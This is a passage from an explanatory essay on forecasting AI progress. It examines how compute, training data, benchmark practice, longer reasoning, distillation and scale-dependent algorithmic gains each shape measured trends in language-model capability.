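Another approach is to remove the influence of release date from the scores and examine what remains. Zhu (2026) did this in *One Capability or Many?*, using a leaderboard from July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting for how much it reasons. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain such correlations, and extracted three factors. The first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared.

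Release date alone explained about half of the variation in this general factor. Zhu then subtracted the part of each benchmark score that a straight-line time trend could predict, and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. The 95% interval ran from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point drop, so the data do not establish that the share fell. When the analysis used only one configuration of each of the 89 distinct models, the drop was 24.1 points.

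The most direct evidence on compute comes from the 58 models with known training compute. Removing the date lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, but removing both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu's likely explanation is that later models are also larger, so date and compute account for much of the same variation. Removing a second variable can also shrink the other factors, which raises the first factor's share of what is left, so the smaller drop does not mean that compute is unimportant.

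Zhu points out that the part of a score that varies with release date includes real progress, because newer models have better data, algorithms and training. It also includes the effect of growing compute. Removing this part helps a buyer compare models of the same age, but it doesn't help a forecaster work out why newer models are better.

### What would separate them

Whitfill suggests solving this with either experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or an instrument. In economics, an instrument is something that changes the supposed cause but has no other connection to the outcome. Here it would have to change how much compute a developer used without changing the quality of its algorithms.

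Either of two effects would make American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China an invalid instrument for compute, even though the restrictions limited some developers' compute for reasons unrelated to those developers' skill. A company that is short of chips has a stronger motive to make its algorithms efficient, and it also has fewer chips for the experiments that would improve them.

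A hardware failure or late delivery just before the main training run would be better, provided that the developer had already settled on a recipe and did not improve it while waiting. Suppose such accidents halved the compute of some models, a reduction of 0.30 tenfold steps, and those models scored 0.24 lower in log-odds than unaffected ones. The slope would be 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 0.8. But models differ so much in efficiency that chance could easily hide an effect of this size. Given the spread Mertens and colleagues found among models from the same developer, a researcher would need about 35 models in each group just to distinguish the effect from zero. Probably too few large training runs have had suitable accidents.

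An experiment needs fewer models because the researcher controls the recipe. To go further than the Llama families, a researcher could train models using a developer's recipes from 2022, 2024 and 2026, each at 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute and recipe date would then be uncorrelated, and hidden quality could not influence the choice of scale. The researcher could measure the effect of compute by comparing models within a recipe, and the effect of better methods by comparing recipes at the same compute.

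The twelve training runs would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3% of a single 10²⁶ FLOP run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments of this general kind, training older and newer designs at much smaller scale. Only the leading developers have the recipes needed to do this for frontier models, and they would still have to assume that gains measured at 10²⁴ FLOP also apply to models trained with a hundred times more compute.

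## What else changed between older and newer models besides compute?

Newer models usually have better training data and more practice at the kinds of questions that benchmarks contain. Many also work through a problem at length before they answer, and some have learned from the outputs of a larger model. Each of these inputs can raise a model's score without changing its position on the compute axis. By the omitted-variable formula, the slope for compute will be too steep if such an input tends to increase with compute, and too shallow if it tends to decrease as compute increases. If developers improve these inputs for all their models every year, but most for the small ones, the over-time slope will overstate the effect of compute and the cross-model slope will understate it.

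### Better training data

In 2019, a typical public dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, the makers of public datasets were starting with scrapes of the whole web and training classifiers to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

Comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, suggests that changes besides compute matter a great deal. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the newer model would use compute about a million times more efficiently. The two architectures do not look different enough to explain that. Epoch AI thinks most of the gain came from data and credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best case for this view. Developers once trained on barely edited web text, but they now process it heavily, add text written by other models,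 and choose the mixture to suit the tasks they want their models to do. They also pay a lot for data. Surge AI, which supplies it, had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

An experiment from September 2026 compared data with the other ingredients of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one public set of training methods (architecture, optimiser and settings) and one public dataset. They trained a model with each of the 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and further models at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP to see how scores rose with compute. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Comparing prediction error would have been unfair, because models are best at predicting text that resembles their training data.

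At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was equivalent to using 12.0 times more compute. Switching from the 2019 methods to the 2025 ones was equivalent to using 3.7 times more. Changing both at once was equivalent to only about 15 times more, or 1.57 times a year, so a forecaster who multiplied the separate gains to get about 44 would overstate the combined gain threefold. Across the grid, the sum of a data effect and a method effect accounted for 88% of the variation in scores, but that does not mean the compute equivalents can be multiplied.

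The split may well be different at the frontier, where developers use about ten million times more compute. Careful data selection helps small models more than large ones because small models have little capacity to waste on useless text. Strict selection also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works less well than training once on a larger, less carefully selected collection. Better methods, however, often help only at scale. Many of them keep large training runs stable or fit them onto more chips, so their main contribution is to let developers use the extra compute. A regression would attribute that contribution to compute.

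The researchers tuned little besides the learning rate, and some results were odd. For example, models trained on the Pile did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, perhaps because the Pile's patents, legal opinions and medical papers were little help with everyday multiple-choice questions. The experiment also left out synthetic text and material written by paid experts. Including them would probably increase the contribution of data.

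One reader objected that the researchers should have compared the models by a form of perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. That would have removed any advantage the newer datasets get from resembling benchmark questions. But someone would still have had to choose the test text, and that choice could have determined the result.

Training data improved in the same years that compute grew, so the slope over time is steeper than compute alone would make it. Among models released in the same year, the direction of the effect is less clear. A company that can afford the most chips can usually also afford the most experts, which makes the slope across models steeper. But Microsoft's Phi models, which are small and trained largely on synthetic text, combine good data with little compute, which makes the slope flatter. They may be why Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft got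 about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did.

### Practice for the test

Selecting better training data can become a way of preparing a model for the test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an explicit version, in which researchers rank documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, train a classifier to recognise the top tenth, and keep only the text it rates highest. The model then trains on a lot of text that resembles test questions, even if it never trains on the questions themselves.

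Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, measured how much such practice contributes. They took 56 base models, meaning models that developers had not yet tuned to follow instructions, and divided them at November 2023. From about that time, technical reports began to mention question-and-answer material in the main training text, or data mixtures that developers had chosen by checking benchmark results. For each test, the researchers fitted an equation of the form

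accuracy = chance level + slope × (log compute above a threshold) + lead of newer models

At equal compute, the newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The researchers then trained every model, old and new, on the same practice material. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. The estimated lead disappeared on both tests, falling to −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K estimate is less precise, so a true lead of 6 points, about a third of the original, is still possible.

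Familiarity with the question format explains the newer models' lead better than leaked test questions do. ARC and HellaSwag, which test science and common sense, are usually scored by which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the text. Newer models had no significant lead on these tests. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with lettered options, a lead appeared, and giving older and newer models equal practice removed it. Scoring MMLU without lettered options also removed the lead. For a given amount of compute, newer models seem to have known little more than older ones but to have been better at answering with a letter.

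On harder tests, equal practice sometimes removed much less of the lead:

| Benchmark | Share of the newer models' lead that disappeared | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | All | None detected |
| GSM8K | All | None detected |
| GPQA (advanced science) | Nearly all | At most 0.2 points |
| MuSR (reasoning) | Nearly all | At most 0.2 points |
| BBH (reasoning) | 40% | 1.5 points, not significant |
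| MATH Level 5 (hard maths) | 33% | Over 1 point, significant |
| MMLU-Pro | 19% | 2.4 points, significant |

The regression on 809 models used MMLU-Pro. If practice accounts for only a fifth of the newer models' lead on that test, most of the shared progress in the regression comes from something else. But the practice material may have been a poor match for the test, because most of the practice questions had four options and MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead that remained after practice fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

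Many newer models are small and trained for longer than is compute-efficient, so even when one only matches an older model trained with equal compute, there has been some progress. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B with similar training compute, so better data or methods presumably made up for the inefficiency.

Later researchers have applied equal practice more widely. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* covers 61 models and 24 benchmarks, and finds that rankings on different tests agree better after each model has had the same preparation. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) asked whether training in reasoning is itself partly practice for the tests. Versions of a 7-billion-parameter maths model from Alibaba that various groups had trained further to reason scored 27 percentage points higher on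 average than the original.

Wang and Heckel then briefly trained all the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for good answers. They started with one problem whose answer they supplied, then used the test questions without answers, treating the answer a model gave most often to each question as correct. Afterwards the gap had almost vanished, though models distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead.

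Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity with the task. Memorised test questions probably don't explain the gains, since models did equally well on questions held back from the training course. But the course was itself reinforcement learning on maths problems, so it may have taught the base model some of the same reasoning skill. A safer conclusion is that a short course can reproduce most of the gain in small maths models. The experiment provides little evidence about large models trained to act over many steps.

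Developers have good reason to keep tuning their models for benchmarks. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a game-theoretic analysis, proves that current benchmarks leave developers without a Nash equilibrium, meaning that some developer can always do better by changing its strategy alone. Under mild conditions, tuning all models equally before the test creates a single equilibrium in which models are ranked by their underlying quality.

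Practice became more common as compute grew, so it inflates both the slope over time and estimates of algorithmic progress. When models were given equal practice, the improvement since November 2023 in the best score at each level of compute was only a sixth as large. Among models of the same age, the bias depends on which developers practise most. Models trained on both English and Chinese led mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, but equal practice removed that lead. If developers with little compute practise most, the slope across models will be too shallow.

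Practice also lowers the training compute at which scores start to rise. Without practice, older models scored near chance on MMLU until about 10²² FLOP. After 64,000 practice examples, their scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the R² of a straight line fitted to the scores rose from 0.63 to 0.95. A forecaster who fits a line to models without practice therefore combines a flat range with a steep one, and the slope depends on how many models fall in each.

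### Reasoning before the answer

Training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses to answer questions. This mattered little when models answered immediately. Since OpenAI released its first o1 models in September 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which can multiply the compute used per question without adding much to training compute.

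Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much extra pretraining compute would give the same benefit as reasoning training. It fits a curve relating compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, the probable starting point for o1, would have needed to match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold gain, with a central value of about tenfold. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

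The estimate is rough because outsiders do not know for certain which model each reasoning model started from. It also ignores improvements in pretraining, which could make the gain from reasoning look too small. The gain also depends on the task. Mathematics improved greatly, but about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, including a test of guessing where a photograph was taken.

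The newer model has had more training and writes longer answers, and both contribute to the tenfold figure. To separate the two effects, Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. Epoch AI attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer answers. But even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so longer answers also explain some of the half attributed to training.

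An analysis from October 2025 corrected for this with the same data. It drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the older model fell below that line at its own length. The vertical distance is the gain from training at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more:

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
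|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These figures describe one pair of models and assume that Anthropic built the newer one from the older. They also make training look less important than it was. Training taught the model to make good use of answers up to 30 times as long, and the older model would probably have gained much less from the same extra length. Because training and longer answers work together, the share of the improvement credited to each depends on which one the analyst introduces first. The table is more useful as a guide to costs, because most of the improvement requires the user to pay for a longer answer every time.

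Longer answers also help time horizons grow. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that evaluators check that each model had a large enough token budget, so the trend includes any gains from using more compute on a task.

A tenfold gain can account for only a small part of that trend. Whitfill and colleagues' slope implies that ten times more compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer, or about one and a half doublings. The frontier horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, so it grows that much in about four and a half months. Either reasoning helped much more on METR's tasks than on Epoch AI's benchmarks, or developers kept finding gains after the first reasoning models.

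The fast trend is unlikely to result from how METR timed its human testers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in those times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The choice of tasks matters more. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days when METR changed its set of tasks, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a post on the January 2026 update.

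Reasoning raised frontier scores while adding little to training compute, so it steepens the over-time slope. But in a cross-section that mixes small reasoning models with large ordinary ones, the fitted line would be too flat and might even slope downwards. For example, o1-mini had the highest ECI score of September 2024, though OpenAI offered it as a smaller and cheaper model. Mertens and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out reasoning models, so their estimate of shared progress misses one of the largest recent improvements.

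People discussing MIRI's high estimate disagreed about whether reasoning should count as algorithmic progress. A critic listed reasoning training among the reasons to think the estimate was too high. The reply was that algorithmic progress means adopting better methods, as the field did with the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Both positions are defensible, because training a model to reason is a better method, but producing an answer twenty times as long also uses more compute. A forecaster who combines the two into one yearly efficiency gain implicitly assumes that answers will keep getting longer.

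### Compute spent on other models, and on reinforcement learning

Distillation also hides some of the compute behind a model. A distilled model learns from a larger one, called its teacher, but Epoch AI points out that analysts normally count only the compute used to train the smaller model. Training on synthetic text from a larger model raises the same problem.

Suppose ten times more compute adds 10 points to a model's score. A developer trains a large model with 10²⁵ FLOP, which scores 140, and a small one with 10²⁴ FLOP, which would score 130 on its own. Training the small model on the large model's outputs raises its score to 134, so ten times more compute appears to add only 6 points. Counting the large model's compute toward the small one doesn't correct the estimate, because the small model would then have 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the large model, despite its lower score.

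Distillation inflates estimates of algorithmic progress over time. Each year's small models learn from better teacher models, so their scores rise at constant compute, and a regression counts the gain as better algorithms. Frontier models are less affected because they have no stronger model to learn from, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have distilled its reasoning model o3 in part from GPT-4.5.

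Distillation cannot explain every large gain. An online comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares model families that include DeepMind's Gopher (2021) and Cerebras-GPT (2023), each trained at several sizes with a fixed recipe. It finds a more than tenfold saving in compute on HellaSwag without distillation or synthetic text. Better-chosen web text could explain part of that saving.

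Reinforcement learning counts toward total training compute, but developers seldom publish how much they use, and the amount was small at first. Imagine a model trained with 100 units of pretraining compute and 1 unit of reinforcement learning compute. Raising the latter tenfold increases the total by only 9%, from 101 to 110 units. A second tenfold increase brings the total to 200, and a third to 1,100. If each tenfold increase improved the model equally, the first improvement would need little extra compute, but the third would need 5.5 times as much total compute as the second. The over-time slope would fall sharply, even though reinforcement learning had worked equally well throughout.

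### Which gains can continue?

Practicing for a given kind of test produces a mostly one-time gain. Once a model can handle lettered options, more practice adds little, which is why newer models gained much less than older ones from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' practice material. Developers can repeat the gain whenever evaluators introduce a new format, so a capability index that keeps adding benchmarks may keep registering these gains.

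Selecting web text also has a limit, because the web grows slowly and developers can remove the worst pages only once. But they can keep buying expert material, generating synthetic text and building practice environments for reinforcement learning. It is uncertain how far synthetic text can replace new human text, and the experiment with yearly datasets did not test this.

Distillation can continue for as long as the frontier advances, but it mainly helps developers behind the frontier. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets a developer reach an existing level of capability more cheaply, but doesn't help it reach a higher one.

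Longer answers can raise scores further, but in the October 2025 analysis, each equal gain required multiplying the answer length again. A developer that has already made answers 30 times longer would need to make them 900 times longer than the originals to repeat the gain, which would cost far more unless each token became cheaper. On a test with a maximum score, the second 30-fold increase would also raise the score by less.

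The switch to reasoning happened once, but developers can still expand the reinforcement learning behind it. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that growth in horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would account for a sizable share of compute spending. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise thinks that some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, not from greater research effort. No slowdown had appeared in the ECI by November 2026. The frontier gained 12 points in the five months after June, about twice the earlier pace of 14 points a year, though this estimate rests on only two scores.

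Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR's November 2026 update added more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Gains on checkable tasks could therefore continue for some time while forecasts based on them overestimate progress on work that depends on judgment.

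## Can better algorithms be counted as extra compute at every scale?

Forecasts that use effective compute assume that a better method is worth the same multiple of compute for small and large models. This multiple, called the compute-equivalent gain, is the compute the old method needs to reach some level of performance divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level. If the new method needs a quarter of the compute, the gain is fourfold.

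### Parallel and diverging lines

In the earlier toy example, models with 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP had capabilities of 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a new method adds 0.6 to each. The line moves up but keeps its slope of 1 unit per tenfold increase in compute, so the method is worth 10^0.6, or 4 times more compute, at every point. Now suppose that a different method has the same effect at 10²⁴ FLOP but steepens the slope to 1.2:

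| Compute (FLOP) | Old method | Parallel line | Gain | Steeper line | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4× | 3.4 | 2.5× |
| 10²⁴ | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4× | 4.6 | 4× |
| 10²⁵ | 5.0 | 5.6 | 4× | 5.8 | 6.3× |
| 10²⁶ | 6.0 | 6.6 | 4× | 7.0 | 10× |

A researcher who tested both methods only at 10²⁴ FLOP could not tell them apart. The steeper line illustrates scale-dependent progress, in which the gain from a method varies with compute.

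Ho and colleagues assumed parallel lines when they estimated that efficiency improves sixfold a year. In their equation, better recipes raise the constant b but do not change the slope k. They acknowledged that progress might have changed k instead, but left this for future work because checking it would have required frontier models trained at very different scales.

### Small gains on small models

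Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested the assumption with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first posted in November 2025 and since revised. They wanted to know which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated from historical models.

The first experiments were ablations, which remove one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs. The test model was a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. A newer way of encoding word order cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44 compared with the original one, and a newer activation function cut it by a factor of 1.17. The AdamW optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, cut it by a factor of 1.67 compared with a simpler optimiser. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the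 model in a stable range, cut it by a factor of 1.87. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

Multiplying the gains measured separately for each improvement exaggerates their joint effect. When the researchers reversed four of the improvements together, the model needed 1.33 times more compute, whereas multiplying the separate results gives 3.55 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it.

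Switching from an LSTM to a modern transformer improved performance as much as using 7.9 times more compute at this scale. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry a running memory, were the usual design for language models before the transformer appeared in 2017. Including published estimates for the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, brings the total to about 76 times. That is still 290 times too small to explain a 22,000-fold gain.

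### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results of each:

loss above the unavoidable minimum = A ÷ compute^α

The exponent α was 0.093 for modern transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so the transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute-equivalent gain:

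gain = constant × (transformer's compute)^(0.093/0.067 − 1)

The power is 0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage about 2.4 times larger. If the exponents were equal, the power would be zero and the advantage would be constant. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold at the loss a transformer reached with about 10¹⁵ FLOP to 29-fold at the loss it reached with roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

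Changing how developers divide compute between model size and training data also became more valuable with scale, but for a different reason. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with their Chinchilla models that developers should increase parameters and training data about equally. Gundlach and colleagues assumed DeepMind's scaling law was correct and calculated how much compute the older advice would waste. By their formula, switching to the new advice improves compute efficiency by almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and by a factor of about 18 at 10²⁴. These gains apply to a developer who had followed the old advice exactly, and for many models nobody outside the company knows what advice the developer followed.

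Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023, the gains over an LSTM multiply to 3,360:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithm of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the gain in logarithms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

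The large figures are extrapolations from tiny models. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million, which implies training runs of 1 to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 100,000 times less than the frontier in 2023. Over that range, a small error in the exponents greatly changes the result. When the researchers changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. An abstract on the ICML conference's website gives an earlier total of 6,930, twice the current one. The 88% share is more robust, since the two changes accounted for most of the gain in all these tests.

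### The same models, two rates of progress

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency improves by about 63% a year. If the first model uses compute 1,000 times as efficiently as an LSTM would, the model three years later uses it 4,300 times as efficiently. But both models are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, so the yearly progress against that baseline is zero.

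Nobody invented a new method during those three years. The LSTM baseline fell further behind because LSTMs make poor use of large amounts of compute. Even a forecaster who was certain that efficiency relative to LSTMs will keep growing exponentially would have no reason to expect better methods than today's.

The zero in this example depends on mixture-of-experts models having a constant twofold advantage, which is doubtful. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the advantage grows with compute, based on over 300 models trained at the Chinese company Ant Group. The researchers' fitted law predicted a gain of more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP. To test it, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly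 lower loss with about a seventh of the compute.

This test took place near the scale of interest, unlike the comparison with LSTMs. If the gain from mixture-of-experts models also counts as scale-dependent, the scale-dependent share rises from 88% to about 97%. The example of reference dependence would then need a different baseline, such as an earlier mixture-of-experts model of the same design, but the argument would still hold.

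### How often do slopes change?

Most improvements seem to shift the scaling line without changing its slope much. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reports tests on several kinds of task, model and optimiser, none of which had yet changed the exponent. Better architectures only shifted the curves. Gundlach and colleagues' results are similar if LSTMs are excluded. A transformer without the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern version. Even that difference, if real, would roughly double the gain from those improvements between 10¹⁶ FLOP and the frontier of 2023, but the gap between LSTMs and transformers grows far more over the same range.

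Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer a possible theoretical reason for this stability. They argue that general features of today's language models fix the exponents, while data and design change only the coefficients, such as A in the formula above. They divide the avoidable loss into three parts: one shrinks with longer training, one with wider layers and one with more layers. With the best balance of training length, width and depth, the total falls in proportion to compute^(−1/6), whatever the details of the data. Three published sets of models fit this reasonably well, though Liu and Gore present it as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

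Liu and Gore's theory does not rule out a steeper line for transformers than for LSTMs, because one of its mechanisms concerns how transformer layers work together. But it gives a reason to distrust extrapolation from very small models. They expect their law to hold only for large, well-trained models. When they estimated the effects of width and depth in one set of models, they left out the two smallest, which had 70 million and 160 million parameters. Every model in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments was smaller than both.

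Poor tuning can also make parallel lines look as if they diverge or converge. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared newer optimisers such as Muon and SOAP with a carefully tuned AdamW. Using the best new ones was as good as giving AdamW 1.4 times as much compute for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that the settings had been wrong for the larger models. When they adjusted the learning rate and other settings for model size, the gain stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but with the wrong adjustments it quickly vanished as models grew.

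Such errors matter because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues note that at an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss looks like a 40% change in compute. If Gundlach and colleagues tuned their larger LSTMs slightly worse than their smaller ones, the transformer's advantage would seem to grow faster than it really does. They searched for good learning rates for both designs but concede that better settings for LSTMs might exist. Poor tuning would have to add about 6% to the LSTMs' avoidable loss with every tenfold increase in compute to explain the whole difference in slope. That seems like a lot, and Droppo and Elibol had found steeper scaling for transformers in speech modelling, so at least part of the difference is probably real.

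Other optimisers may change the slope. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) finds that the gains from Muon and SOAP stay roughly constant as training gets longer, while ADANA starts behind them and catches up. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) measured scaling exponents of 0.12 and 0.31 for two optimisers in a simplified mathematical model of learning. They leave open whether anything similar happens in large language models.

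### What do the yearly estimates measure?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) uses these findings to question two well-known rates of progress. Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who has never trained a language model. He revised the essay heavily in February 2026 after comments from readers.

One criticized estimate, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every eight months. Suppose that transformers were N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 models and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025 models, and that nobody improved transformers in between. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs would still have risen tenfold over those seven years, or 39% a year. Byrnes argues that much of the measured progress came from this effect of scale.

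A commenter replied that the regression included many models from after 2018, with different dates and amounts of compute. If later transformers had been no better than earlier ones at equal compute, the regression should have found no progress among them. The objection is fair in principle, but the equation allowed only one pair of exponents for the whole period, so part of the transformers' steeper slope could have been counted as yearly gain. Compute and date were so closely correlated that the data probably could not show how much.

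Byrnes also questions a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their maximum speed. When it buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and utilisation falls to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might call this recovery a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. Anyone who calculates compute growth by assuming that the new chips run at 60% utilisation has already counted the same improvement.

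Byrnes guesses that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better architectures and optimisers have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, Byrnes considered nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 for about $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The 600-fold saving could come from 6× cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that the account is possible.

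Readers also pointed out that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a few inventions, and they listed many others that recent models use. One of the researchers replied that most of these came after 2023, when the study ends. Anson Ho, who led the eight-month estimate, accepts in Epoch AI's review that scale-dependent changes explain an important part of past gains, but doubts an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. Ho also notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

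### Adding yearly gains to compute growth

A forecaster who ignores scale dependence can count the benefit of an old invention twice. Suppose developers keep the modern transformer unchanged and train it with ten times more compute. The base-10 logarithm of the avoidable loss falls by 0.093 on the fitted curve. The transformer's efficiency gain over LSTMs also grows 2.4-fold, so effective compute measured against LSTMs rises 24-fold. Multiplying the LSTM slope by the logarithm of this increase gives the correct answer, 0.067 × log₁₀ 24 = 0.093. Using the slope from today's transformers instead gives 0.129, nearly 40% too much, because that steeper slope already includes the transformer's growing advantage.

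Using the old slope throughout avoids this error, but the forecast will still be wrong if compute starts growing at a different rate. When compute grows fourfold a year, the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows 1.7-fold a year, even though the transformer doesn't change. A forecaster who attributes that growth to a steady stream of new algorithms would expect effective compute to grow 3.4-fold a year if compute only doubled. It would actually grow 2.6-fold, because the advantage depends on compute and would grow only 1.3-fold a year.

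The LSTM gap cannot have inflated every estimate, because Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate comes from recent language models, which are nearly all transformers. Mixture-of-experts designs and reinforcement learning could have inflated that rate in a similar way. If newer methods work better at scale, that could also explain why the slope for compute rose over time in the regression on 809 models, though the rise may have been due to chance.

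Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) compares progress with and without growing compute, using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper that reported larger gains. Efficiency relative to LSTMs doubled about every 7 months as compute grew from 2017 to 2025. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the original switch to transformers.

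This suggests slower progress from algorithms whenever compute stays fixed. But Forethought adds that past rates may also underestimate future progress. Larger training runs could make methods useful that looked useless on small models, and a method that has the same effect as tripling compute today could have a much larger effect at a later scale. A single yearly multiplier doesn't show how a method's benefit changes with scale, so a forecaster would need to test each new method at several scales.

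## How does the choice of models change the trend?

The average score of AI models can rise because developers improve their models, or because they stop releasing weak ones. Economists would call the second case a composition effect, which is a change in a trend caused by a change in which units are sampled. Composition effects have made some wage trends look too steep and others too flat.

### Immigrants' earnings and the business cycle

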